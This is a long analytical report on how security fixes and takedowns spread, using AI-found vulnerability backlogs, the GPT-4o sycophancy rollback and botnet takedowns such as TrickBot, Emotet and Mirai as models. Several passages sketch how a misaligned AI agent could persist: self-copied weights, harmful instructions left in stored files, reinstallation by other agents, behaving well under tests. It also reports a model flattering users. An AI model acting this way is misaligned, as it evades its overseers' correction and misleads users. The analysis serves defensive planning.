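AI systems now find flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source programs, and keeps a public ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November the ledger marked 217 flaws as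 fixed, while 4,866 were with maintainers and still open. Maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the confirmed flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind these figures, counts nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September.

But the ledger leaves out much of the repair work. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch what they find in their own products, and those fixes never appear in the ledger. Anthropic wrote in an update on the project that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Many reports to maintainers are also of doubtful value. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not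 describe vulnerabilities.

A flaw with no patch has a coverage of zero, however quickly owners install updates. In the older data, waiting for a patch was rarely the main delay, since patching began within a week of public disclosure for 77% of the flaws. Most flaws in the Glasswing backlog are not public, so attackers would have to find them independently. VulnCheck knew of only two cases in which attackers had used a published flaw credited to Anthropic. The backlog has probably done little harm so far, but it will matter more as attackers get equally good tools for finding flaws.

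AI could also write the missing patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models on six serious flaws in 2026 and found that they seldom produced a complete repair. Often a patch closed only some of the routes to a flaw, so it would have low efficacy even on machines that installed it. The two models' developers have since released stronger ones, so the success rate may already be out of date. An AI-written patch would also still have to reach the machines that need it.

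### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates remove the need for each owner to act. Nappa and colleagues cite Gkantsidis and colleagues' study of 300 million Windows Update users, which found that 80% received a new patch within 24 hours. About 90% of users also had every earlier patch, compared with fewer than 5% before Microsoft turned automatic updates on by default. The study could not include machines on which somebody had turned Windows Update off, so the patched share of all Windows machines would be lower.

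Chrome has always updated itself, and estimates of how fast its updates spread differ for a similar reason. Dübendorfer and colleagues used records of visits to Google's servers and found that 97% of active Chrome browsers had a new version within 21 days. In Nappa and colleagues' records, which include browsers that people had installed but rarely opened, Chrome patches took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable machines and 447 days to reach 95%.

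If the half-life had stayed at 15 days, Chrome would have been 90% patched in about 50 days. It took longer, and halving the unpatched share from 10% to 5% took about 200 days. Most of the remaining copies probably seldom ran, and so seldom checked for updates. Stored copies of a misaligned agent would pose the same problem.

The speed of automatic updates also makes mistakes more damaging. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its protection software, and Windows machines that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Many of the machines could not download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.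 Six days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

Vendors can limit this risk by sending an update to a small group of machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed and watched them for an hour, it would have had about 85,000 to repair. This delays the update for everyone else. A one-day delay hardly matters if organisations take 43 days to patch a flaw fully, but a worm that doubles every hour could infect most open hosts within that day.

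Pressure to patch quickly makes such precautions harder to keep. *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described how four major US systems broke within six days in November 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that the US director of national intelligence had blamed one of the outages, at the National Security Agency, on the rush to patch flaws found by AI. The government and the companies involved said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack, so hurried patching may explain only some of them.

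In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that careless haste raises the risk of downtime. *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted people to be ready for mass outages to become normal. Testing for longer is also risky, as the US Navy found with Welchia.

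### Replacing a hosted model

When a company runs an AI model on its own servers, users do not have to install anything. The ChatGPT app, for example, sends each message to servers that OpenAI controls, where a model writes the reply. Replacing that model changes the behaviour of every copy of the app, including copies that nobody has updated for months. The main exception is business software tied to a particular version of a model, which may keep using that version until the operator retires it.

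OpenAI had to do this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update went out on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored it for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

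The episode lasted about five days. Replacing the model took only one of them, and recognising the problem took longer. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. Ordinary users noticed the flattery within days. A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could go unnoticed for much longer, and the operator can't begin even a one-day rollback until it knows one is needed.

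| Fix | Who installed it | Early progress | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed patch, top million sites | Site owners | At least half in 2 days | 6–13% after two months |
| Adobe Flash patches | Mostly computer owners | Half in 247 days | Few patches ever reached 90% |
| Exploited flaws in 2025 | Organisations' own staff | 65% in 28 days | 9% with no near-term prospect of a fix |
| Chrome updates | Vendor | Half in 15 days | 5% after 447 days |
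| Windows Update | Vendor | 80% in 24 hours | Machines with updates turned off |
| GPT-4o rollback | Operator | Complete in about 24 hours | Earlier replies and whatever users had saved |

The rollback could not take back the replies GPT-4o had already given or the decisions people had based on them. It also did not by itself change the notes that ChatGPT can save about a user and draw on in later conversations, so a note saved while the sycophantic version was in use could still influence the restored model. OpenAI wrote that this memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Similarly, patching Heartbleed did not secure private keys that had already leaked.

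### What a hosted fix cannot reach

This stored material could matter more for AI agents than it did for ChatGPT. Many agents run on their owner's machine and store their configuration files, saved notes and standing instructions there, but send requests to a hosted model. When the operator replaces the model, the new one reads the same files. If those files contain harmful instructions, whether written by a misaligned agent or received from another agent, the new model might follow them and pass them on.

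Replacing the model then has 100% coverage, but its efficacy depends on how often the new model ignores what it finds. With an R0 of 3, the replacement would have to cut each agent's chance of reinfection by more than two-thirds to stop the spread. The operator can search notes on its own servers, but the owners of other machines have to clean their own files and turn on protective settings themselves.

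Downloaded models are harder to fix. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently. Paul Roetzer, discussing the GPT-4o episode for the Marketing AI Institute, said that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back". The developer can publish corrected weights, but the people running the old ones decide whether to switch, so the fix would spread slowly, like other fixes that owners install themselves. If an agent had copied its own weights to another machine, there might be nobody there willing to switch.

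The share of agents outside the operator's control therefore limits what a hosted fix can achieve, just as the never-patched share limits an ordinary patch. Suppose 80% of a population runs on a hosted model and 20% on downloaded weights that nobody replaces. If the new hosted model resists reinfection completely, a one-day replacement stops any infection with an R0 below 5. With an R0 of 10, the infection can keep spreading among the 20%, with an effective reproduction number of 2, even after the operator has fixed every copy it hosts.

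## TrickBot, GameOver Zeus and Emotet: attacks on botnet controllers

Most botnets depend on servers, as apps built on a hosted AI model do, so defenders who seize a botnet's controller can disarm every infected machine at once. This is much faster than cleaning the machines one by one, but the software stays on them and its operators usually remain free.

The effect of seizing a botnet's controller depends on whether the software needs that controller to spread. Conficker could spread without one, so it kept growing for nearly two years after defenders cut it off from its authors. Botnets that spread by email mostly need their controllers, because their operators organise the mailings and keep changing the attachments. In the SIS model, seizing such a botnet's controller brings the spreading rate β close to zero, and the infection then shrinks as fast as owners clean or replace their machines.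 If the operators get a working controller back, β returns to its old value.

### How operators reach infected machines

In the simplest botnets, every infected machine contacts the same few servers. An operator who loses those servers loses control of the botnet, unless the machines can find replacements.

A layered botnet puts relays between the infected machines and the operators' main servers. Emotet's machines contacted an outer tier of servers, which forwarded the traffic to a higher tier. According to Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022), infected computers that the operators had turned into relays made up as much as 80% of the Emotet control servers it reported in 2019. The operators could easily replace a lost relay because they had plenty of other infected computers to use.

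In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of others, and orders pass from one to the next. In the 2013 study *SoK: P2PWNED*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues tested how well the peer-to-peer botnets of the time could withstand a takedown. To take one down, defenders have to get their own servers onto the machines' lists, remove the other entries so that the machines can reach only those servers, and block every backup route to the operators.

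To isolate a machine, defenders have to replace every genuine peer in its list, so their success rate for each entry has to be almost perfect. A machine infected with GameOver Zeus accepted new peers until it knew about 50. If defenders replaced each of 50 entries with probability 0.99, they would replace all of them on only 61% of machines. The other 39% would still have at least one genuine peer that could pass on orders. If the probability were 0.999, defenders would isolate 95% of machines.

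Peers can also repair one another. When Rossow and colleagues isolated single machines as a test, those that accepted incoming connections soon recovered, because other machines still had them on their lists and sent them new entries. Machines behind a firewall could not recover this way. A takedown therefore has to reach the whole network at about the same time.

Defenders may not know how large the network is. When the team mapped the Sality botnet by asking each machine for its list of peers, they found fewer than 3% of the addresses that contacted a listening machine they had planted. Fixing every machine found by asking would therefore have covered less than 3% of the network. Every botnet in the study was still vulnerable to at least one kind of disruption, but Sality was among the hardest to disrupt because its machines rated their peers by how reliably they had answered and kept the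 best ones.

### TrickBot

TrickBot appeared in 2016 as a program for stealing bank details, and criminals later used it to install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. In the autumn of 2020, Microsoft and its partners targeted TrickBot's servers under court orders, while a Pentagon hacking unit ran a separate operation. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* explains that both groups feared ransomware attacks on the US election of 3 November.

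Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reported that by 18 October the company and its partners had eliminated 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure. They had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they initially identified and 58 of the 59 that the operators then tried to add, for a total of 120 out of 128. The 94% covers only servers that Microsoft knew about and does not measure the share of infected machines that the operators could no longer reach. SecurityWeek reported that the operation had at first isolated only a small percentage of those machines.

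Microsoft and its partners found and disabled some of the replacement servers in under three hours. If all 59 had lasted three hours and the operators had added them evenly over a week, only about one would have been running at any moment. This was continuous removal, applied to servers instead of copies, and it could suppress TrickBot only while somebody kept doing it. Microsoft had promised to continue until election day and went back to court for new orders as new servers appeared. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the situation at any one moment.

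TrickBot survived the takedown. It had new servers within days and launched new attacks after a few weeks, according to The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries in the roughly eleven months after the takedown, and concluded that keeping a botnet down is harder than taking it down. TrickBot topped Check Point's list of the most common malware in May, June and September 2021.

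Microsoft's operation may have met its own goal, which was to disrupt TrickBot at the height of the election, but it did not end the botnet. The United States charged and detained two of TrickBot's programmers in 2021, but the botnet's leaders stayed free and kept it running.

TrickBot's operators shut it down themselves on 24 February 2022. According to The Record, they did so mainly because security products had become good at recognising the program, which made it hard to infect new machines and sell access to them, and because the Conti ransomware gang had recruited several of TrickBot's senior members. Better detection on ordinary computers, which works like an immunising fix, therefore seems to have done more lasting damage than the loss of 120 servers.

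### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus stole bank passwords and installed Cryptolocker, an early form of ransomware. Researchers had spent years attacking the central servers of earlier Zeus botnets, and in September 2011 GameOver Zeus switched to peer-to-peer control.

GameOver Zeus's operators had several ways to reach an infected computer. Updates passed from peer to peer, while stolen data and commands travelled through certain infected computers that acted as relays. A computer that had gone a week without an update would try some fixed addresses and then, if those failed, look for a new peer list at one of 1,000 domain names that changed every week. Rossow and colleagues had warned in 2013 that any takedown would be temporary while these backup routes stayed open. As with Conficker, defenders who missed even one domain name could have let the operators regain control.

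*Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) explains that corrupting the peer lists stopped infected computers from passing information to each other, but not from communicating with their relays. A computer switched to a new relay only when the old one stopped responding, so defenders needed Internet providers to help cut off the old relays.

The operation began on Friday 30 May 2014. US courts ordered domain registries to redirect the fallback names, the Russian registry blocked its share, and 20 American Internet providers also blocked the names in case any were missed. *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014) adds that police seized servers in 11 countries. Lincoln Daily News reported that Ukrainian authorities had already seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on 7 May. *GameOver* (2014), by CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, explains that the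 timing mattered because the operators could have used the first few hours to take the botnet back if their own servers had still been running.

Six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that all or nearly all of the active infected computers now communicated only with the defenders' server. The number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%, so defenders had cut almost the whole botnet off from its controllers while most of the copies were still in place.

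A fall of 31% in six weeks is still fast. At that rate the infection would halve in about eleven weeks, compared with 18 months for Conficker. GameOver Zeus got most of its new victims through spam that its operators paid for, so after the takedown there were probably few new infections to offset the clean-up. Publicity also helped. Addis and Garrick describe a massive uptake of antivirus tools in the United Kingdom, where the number of addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds.

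Kaspersky's *Hunting the Hydra* reported that users had perhaps two weeks to clean their computers before the operators brought up new servers and recovered at least part of the botnet. The operators tried again with a new version, which Dell SecureWorks found in spam on 10 July. It had dropped peer-to-peer control and relied on 1,000 generated domain names a day. Dell's researchers took over one of those names and saw 177 infected systems in twelve hours.

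The new version grew quickly for a while. Infosecurity Magazine's *GameOver Zeus Variant Begins Exponential Botnet Build* reports that the security company Arbor counted 8,494 victims on 25 July, after a large spam campaign, and 6,173 a few days later. Over three weeks Arbor recorded 12,353 addresses. The law firm Hunton relayed an estimate that the original had infected 500,000 to one million computers, which would put the new version at between 1% and 2.5% of the original's size. CrowdStrike counted more than two million infections for the original.

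The original machines took instructions only from the defenders, so the operators could not use them for the new version and had to find every victim from scratch. More than a year after the takedown, Sandee and colleagues, one of whom worked on the case for the FBI, still dated the end of GameOver Zeus to June 2014.

That success depended on keeping control of the fallback names. Addis and Garrick ended their talk by asking what would happen when the court orders expired, and suggested a permanent registrar to hold such names indefinitely.

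### Emotet

The police went further with Emotet and deleted the copies. Emotet arrived in email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including TrickBot's operators. In the last week of January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers from the inside, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

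JD Supra's *U.S. Takes Part in Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Netwalker Ransomware and Emotet*, drawing on an FBI warrant application, reports that on about 26 January officers replaced the Emotet program on some of those servers with their own file. The botnet's update system delivered the file to infected computers, so the police did not have to find them. The computers then reported to police servers, and on 25 April an instruction from the German federal police made Emotet uninstall itself.

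Estimates of how many computers this cleaned differ about twentyfold. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* says roughly one million. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes a German police statement from nine days earlier that more than 50,000 systems had been redirected to the police. The smaller number seems more plausible for computers that were still active, since Black Lotus Labs had seen an average of 40,000 a day in 2019. The larger number may be partly based on the 1.6 million addresses that the U.S. Department of Justice reported, but those had accumulated over nine and a half months.

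The removal looked close to complete, and researchers considered Emotet dead for most of 2021. But WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) pointed out that the instruction did not erase other malware that had come in through the botnet. Emotet had often installed TrickBot, so TrickBot's operators may still have controlled some of the cleaned computers.

The security blog cyber.wtf (2021) reports that on the evening of 14 November 2021, machines infected with TrickBot downloaded a program that turned out to be Emotet, compiled less than an hour before. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* (2022) reports that TrickBot had sent Emotet to one group of its machines three times in 2020, but that this time the command went to all of them. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites the view of AdvIntel researchers that Conti's operators played a large part in Emotet's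 return.

How fast Emotet recovered depends on the measure. Ladutska and colleagues at Check Point reported that its activity almost immediately reached at least half its January 2021 level. Black Lotus Labs, which counted infected computers contacting the control servers, saw the servers return in November but few infected computers until mid-January 2022. By early March it had counted about 130,000 infected computers in total, 8% of the earlier 1.6 million, though over less than half as long a period. The Check Point figure probably reflects how much Emotet was being sent out, while the Black Lotus Labs figure probably reflects how many computers it controlled.

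The new botnet was also less stable at first. After 4 March, the number of active infected computers fell to 2,855 and the number of outer-tier control servers to 36. By 8 March, they had risen back to 6,435 and 62.

### When another botnet can restore the lost one

A fix that removed every copy of Emotet could still have failed, because a separate botnet, TrickBot, could reinstall it. If TrickBot had controlled 100,000 machines and the new program had installed successfully on one in ten, Emotet would have gone from nothing to 10,000 copies in a day. Growing to that size from a single surviving copy would have taken more than 13 doublings. The slow start in the Black Lotus Labs data suggests that TrickBot supplied far fewer lasting infections than this, and that its main contribution was to start the first ones. According to Ladutska and colleagues, the first infected machines then began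 sending the spam that infected others.

Defenders therefore have to measure coverage over everything that can reinstall the software. The April instruction may have reached nearly all of Emotet, but none of TrickBot. In 2013, Rossow and colleagues gave a similar warning about botnets that mainly install other programs. Such a botnet can recover through a program it installed earlier, so they advised checking those programs before a takedown. They searched the add-ons of one large botnet, ZeroAccess, and found none that could restore it.

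Each botnet had a working ally when it was attacked. Emotet was still running when Microsoft attacked TrickBot in October 2020, and TrickBot had recovered by the time police seized Emotet three months later. Within days of the October attack, Microsoft saw TrickBot's operators turn to a competing gang for help, trying to deliver through it what they had previously delivered themselves.

The equivalent among AI agents would be a second group of agents, perhaps running on a different model, with permission to install software on the same machines. Replacing the first group's model would not affect the second group, which could reinstall the first group's old version from a stored copy.

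### Regrowth by copying and rebuilding by people

When copies regrow on their own, the size of the remainder matters a great deal, and a remainder of zero ends the matter. People can rebuild from zero. To include them, add a constant m to the SIS equation for the share of hosts that operators infect per unit of time through their own efforts:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI + m.

With m, the infection doesn't die out even when β is below γ, and while it is rare it settles at about

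m/(γ − β).

If operators infect 1,000 machines a day and the infection would otherwise shrink by 10% a day, the population settles at around 10,000 machines. If it would shrink by 20% a day instead, the population settles at around 5,000, and it falls to zero only if the operators stop infecting machines.

TrickBot had 140,000 victims in eleven months, or about 420 a day. If each infection lasted 30 days, that rate would have kept about 12,600 machines infected at any time, even if TrickBot had never spread from one machine to another. Its operators could afford this, since they spent more than $20 million on their infrastructure in a single year, according to an estimate quoted by The Record.

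Peer-to-peer botnets have a similar history. Researchers believe that Waledac, which appeared in December 2008, succeeded the Storm botnet, and that Kelihos succeeded Waledac in 2010. Defenders took over the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and a third was running by that November. Rossow and colleagues judged that the same method would have worked on the third, because its design had hardly changed. Defenders had a reliable fix for each version, but the operators kept releasing new ones.

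An AI agent that could rent servers, rewrite its own software and look for new machines would be doing the operators' work, so a single surviving copy might be enough for both regrowth and rebuilding.

More recent operations have also slowed botnets more often than ended them. In August 2023, the FBI and its partners seized Qakbot's servers and deleted the malware from victims' computers. Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Emails carrying a new version appeared that December. In May 2025, Microsoft and several governments seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. By July, Lumma was targeting about as many accounts as before.

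Police also targeted several botnets at once that month, which should make it harder for one botnet to restore another. One of them, DanaBot, returned with a new version in November.

| Operation | What defenders removed | What they left | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Every known route to the infected machines | Operators; 69% of infections after six weeks | Small successor after six weeks; original network did not return |
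| TrickBot, 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | Operators; most infected machines | New servers in days, new attacks in weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers, then copies | Operators; TrickBot | New version after ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Servers and copies | Operators | New version after about four months |
| Lumma, 2025 | About 2,300 domains | Operators | Near its usual level in about two months |
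| DanaBot, 2025 | Servers | Some operators | New version after about six months |

The times are only roughly comparable, because a new version may have very few victims when somebody first spots it, whereas the Lumma figure describes a recovery to nearly full activity. They suggest that deleting copies as well as seizing servers delays recovery by months, while seizing most of TrickBot's servers delayed it by only weeks, but six cases with different operators can't establish that.

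GameOver Zeus's weak recovery is the hardest outcome to explain by what defenders removed. Its operators were still free and still had the code, and the spam botnet that had delivered the original could deliver the successor. They had as good a chance of rebuilding as Emotet's operators did, but in the first weeks the new botnet reached only a tiny fraction of the old one's size. One possible reason is that a second attempt became less attractive after the United States publicly named and charged the man it accused of running the botnet.

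## Mirai and its successors: cleaned devices that are infected again

Emotet and TrickBot reached most of their victims by email, so somebody had to open an attachment. Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, spreads without anyone's help. Its copies search the Internet for security cameras, video recorders, home routers and similar devices, and log in with factory passwords that the owners never changed. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, peaked at 600,000 in November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. If it started from one device, it doubled about every 75 minutes during those first 20 hours.

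Like Code Red, Mirai runs only in memory, so restarting a device deletes it. But restarting doesn't change the factory password, so the next copy that finds the device can log in the same way. If owners had restarted 99% of the infected devices at once during those first hours, Mirai would have returned to its previous size in a little over eight hours.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven real devices that still had their factory settings, restarted them and put them back on the Internet. The restart stopped Mirai every time, but six of the devices were infected again, after an average of 2 minutes for a router and 47 minutes for the storage unit that took longest. The seventh refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed attempt. That delay worked as an immunising fix, though it may not have been designed to stop Mirai.

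An owner therefore has to change the password and then restart the device, in that order. If the owner restarts it first and then looks up how to change the password, the device may be infected again before the password is changed. The instructions that Çetin and colleagues helped to write told people to change the password first.

### A trial of quarantine

The trial took place at a European Internet provider with several million customers. When the provider learned that a customer had a device infected with Mirai, it could quarantine the whole connection. The customer could then reach only 41 approved websites, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Any other address led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, which nobody verified. Those who were quarantined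 repeatedly within 30 days had to ask the provider's staff to release them.

Between November 2017 and April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same information, or no notice for 14 days. They tracked the infections with decoy devices and blocks of unused Internet addresses, where Mirai's searches show up. They counted a customer as never cleaned if the customer's connection showed any sign of Mirai in the three weeks after the 14 days. The table also includes three groups that were not randomly assigned.

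| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with an older message, earlier in 2017 | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked better than no notice (p = 0.036), while email made no detectable difference. The counts behind the percentages are small, though, with 3 customers still infected after quarantine, 9 after an email and 11 after no notice.

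Email failed partly because people missed it. Only half of the interviewed email recipients remembered getting the message, whereas all the interviewed customers in the trial's quarantine group did. Understanding the message mattered less. About a third of quarantined customers told the provider they had run antivirus software on their PC, although this can't remove Mirai from a camera. But 42% of quarantined customers mentioned unplugging a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got an email, and a camera isn't infected and can't be infected while it is unplugged.

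### Recovery without a warning

Three-quarters of the customers who received no notice were clean after two weeks, compared with 92% of quarantined customers, so most of the quarantined customers' cleanups would probably have happened anyway. Quarantine cut the share still infected from 26% to 8%. Without a comparison group, the full 92% would have been attributed to quarantine.

Ordinary restarts explain how Mirai disappeared from these devices. In the group that received no notice, 37% of infections vanished within an hour. Business customers, who are more likely to leave equipment running, recovered more slowly. But restarts don't explain why the devices stayed clean. The laboratory devices stayed clean for less than an hour, while these customers showed no sign of infection for at least three weeks. Of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier, only 5 were infected again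 in the following five months.

Çetin and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The provider knew which customer had each address, so changing addresses could not have hidden an infection. Nobody in the group received another security warning, and Mirai was as active as before. Some owners may have taken a storage device to a friend's house, where Mirai infected it, and then brought it home to a network that shielded it. That would account for a few cases at most, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for the rest.

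### Rival strains on the same devices

A worldwide study from the same period found far more reinfection. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Griffioen (2022) reports measurements made with Christian Doerr in early 2018, when criminals had turned Mirai's published source code into many competing versions. Griffioen and Doerr ran 7,500 decoy devices for six weeks and recorded 300 million login attempts from about 204,000 sources. A flaw in how Mirai generates random numbers let them work out when each attacking device was infected.

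Researchers found 39 versions of Mirai. On an average day, about 27,000 devices became infected and about as many became clean. Of the new infections, 88.5% were on devices that had been infected before. Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average, and cleaned devices were reinfected after an average of 33 hours.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Çetin and colleagues counted a relapse within five weeks as part of the same infection, so their 5% excludes the quick reinfections that dominate Griffioen's data. Some devices probably stay exposed and are reinfected every few days, while others become permanently unreachable to Mirai.

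Each version blocks the route it used to get in, which keeps rivals out until the device restarts. Griffioen describes one device that was usually reinfected by the same version after a restart, but sometimes by another. Removing one version therefore does little for the device's owner, because competing versions are searching for the same open devices.

These durations give a rough estimate of how many devices a fix would have to reach. A device that is infected for 12 hours and then clean but vulnerable for 33 is infected 27% of the time. If Mirai spread only by copying itself, the formula for the endemic level would give an R0 of about 1.4, and a perfect fix would have to reach just over 27% of vulnerable devices. But the laboratory devices that caught Mirai again did so after about 20 minutes on average. If every vulnerable device were reinfected that quickly, R0 would be around 35 and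 the fix would have to reach 97%. The 27% figure is probably more accurate for the average device, and the 97% figure for devices connected directly to the Internet.

Mirai spreads by copying itself, but its operators also run servers that push it onto lists of known devices. Griffioen saw bursts in which one version suddenly took over many devices, which random searching would not produce. He estimated that each copy made 1.0033 new ones on average and concluded that Mirai would die out without the operators' pushes.

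That conclusion is plausible, but the figure doesn't establish it, because each copy replaces itself about once in any infection at its endemic level. If the pushes stopped, fewer devices would be infected and more would be open to infection, so each remaining copy would find new hosts more easily. Mirai might then die out or settle at a lower level.

### Hajime

Herwig, Harvey and colleagues found in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* that another botnet, Hajime, blocked four of the entrances Mirai used as soon as it infected a device, presumably to keep others out. Unlike Welchia, it didn't install a patch. It had launched no attacks, and some people suspected that its author meant to protect the devices.

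Hajime protected few devices, and only briefly. In early 2018 it had about 40,000 active copies at any time, and half of all copies lasted less than about five hours. Herwig and colleagues suspected that restarts ended most of them but could not confirm it. Copies in the United States didn't last as long as those in India or Brazil, even though an earlier study had found that home routers restart less often in developed countries. Hajime also left open the devices' web settings pages, which were by then Mirai's main way in.

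Hajime was also a risk. Whoever controlled it could have sent every copy a harmful update. When its author added a way to infect another type of router in March 2018, the number of active copies more than doubled in about a day and a half. Another update that month let Hajime survive a restart, so owners could no longer rely on switching a device off and on to remove it.

### Boxes that are infected before anyone buys them

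Changing a password doesn't help if the device's maker built the malware in. In 2023, researchers found BADBOX hidden in the preinstalled software of cheap Android devices, mostly TV streaming boxes. Infected boxes load advertisements that nobody sees and let strangers send Internet traffic through the owner's connection. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company HUMAN saw 74,000 infected devices at first, and that the second version had spread to more than 10 million by 2025.

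Some makers appear to be behind the infections. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) describes how the manufacturer Videostrong hid a backdoor in its boxes and sold criminals access to them. In other cases the owner lets the software in. *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (Krebs, 2025) describes a $400 box, sold through Best Buy and Walmart, that needs intrusive software to work. That software relays other people's traffic.

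Owners can't fix a box like this themselves. The malware returns after a restart or a factory reset because it is part of the factory-installed software. The only company that could send a clean update may be the one that planted the malware. Older cameras and routers are in a similar position if their makers no longer issue updates and their owners can't change the password. All of these devices belong to the never-patched share.

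New sales also keep adding infected hosts, just as the operators' own efforts do in the SIS model. Suppose shops sell 5,000 infected boxes a day and each stays in use for five years on average. The number in use would settle at about 9 million, even if no box infected another. If sales stopped and people retired the same fraction of the remaining boxes each year, the number would take about three and a half years to halve.

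### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Because few owners can clean these devices, companies and police have targeted the controllers. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) states that earlier efforts cut more than 500,000 BADBOX 2.0 devices off from their control servers and that Google removed 24 related apps from its store. The disconnected devices are about 5% of the 10 million, though the two counts may come from different dates and methods.

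In November 2026 HUMAN disrupted a third version, which at its peak produced about 40 billion ad requests a day, more than three times the previous record. Zorz reports that it reused parts of both earlier versions, including a traffic-relay network that had survived under a new name and advertised about 200,000 devices. The operators kept copies of the software in several places, so blocking one did not stop the downloads. HUMAN expects them to adapt again, according to the security news site ThreatRoundup (2026).

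The same month, Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reported that security companies and Japan's National Police Agency had disrupted the Videostrong botnet. By early December, CyberSec24's *GreedyRat Botnet Hijacks Android TV Boxes for Bandwidth* (2026) had described another botnet on TV boxes. GreedyRat installs six to eight programs on each box from legitimate services that pay people to share their connection, and its operators collect the money.

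In late March 2026, international police also took action against Aisuru and Kimwolf, two related botnets used to flood websites with traffic. Aisuru was built on Mirai's code. Kimwolf mostly infected Android TV boxes and reportedly had more than 2 million devices at its peak. In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that such attacks on Russian targets had not eased. Attacks in one country are a poor measure of how many devices are still infected, since attackers could have switched to other botnets. Many were available, including a new one based on Mirai that *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described in August.

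| Botnet | Reported size | Action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Over 500,000 cut off; 24 apps removed | Third version, with record advertising fraud |
| Aisuru and Kimwolf | Kimwolf over 2 million | Police operation, March 2026 | No easing of attacks in Russia by June |
| Videostrong boxes | Over 1.3 million | Disruption announced in November 2026 | Too early to know |
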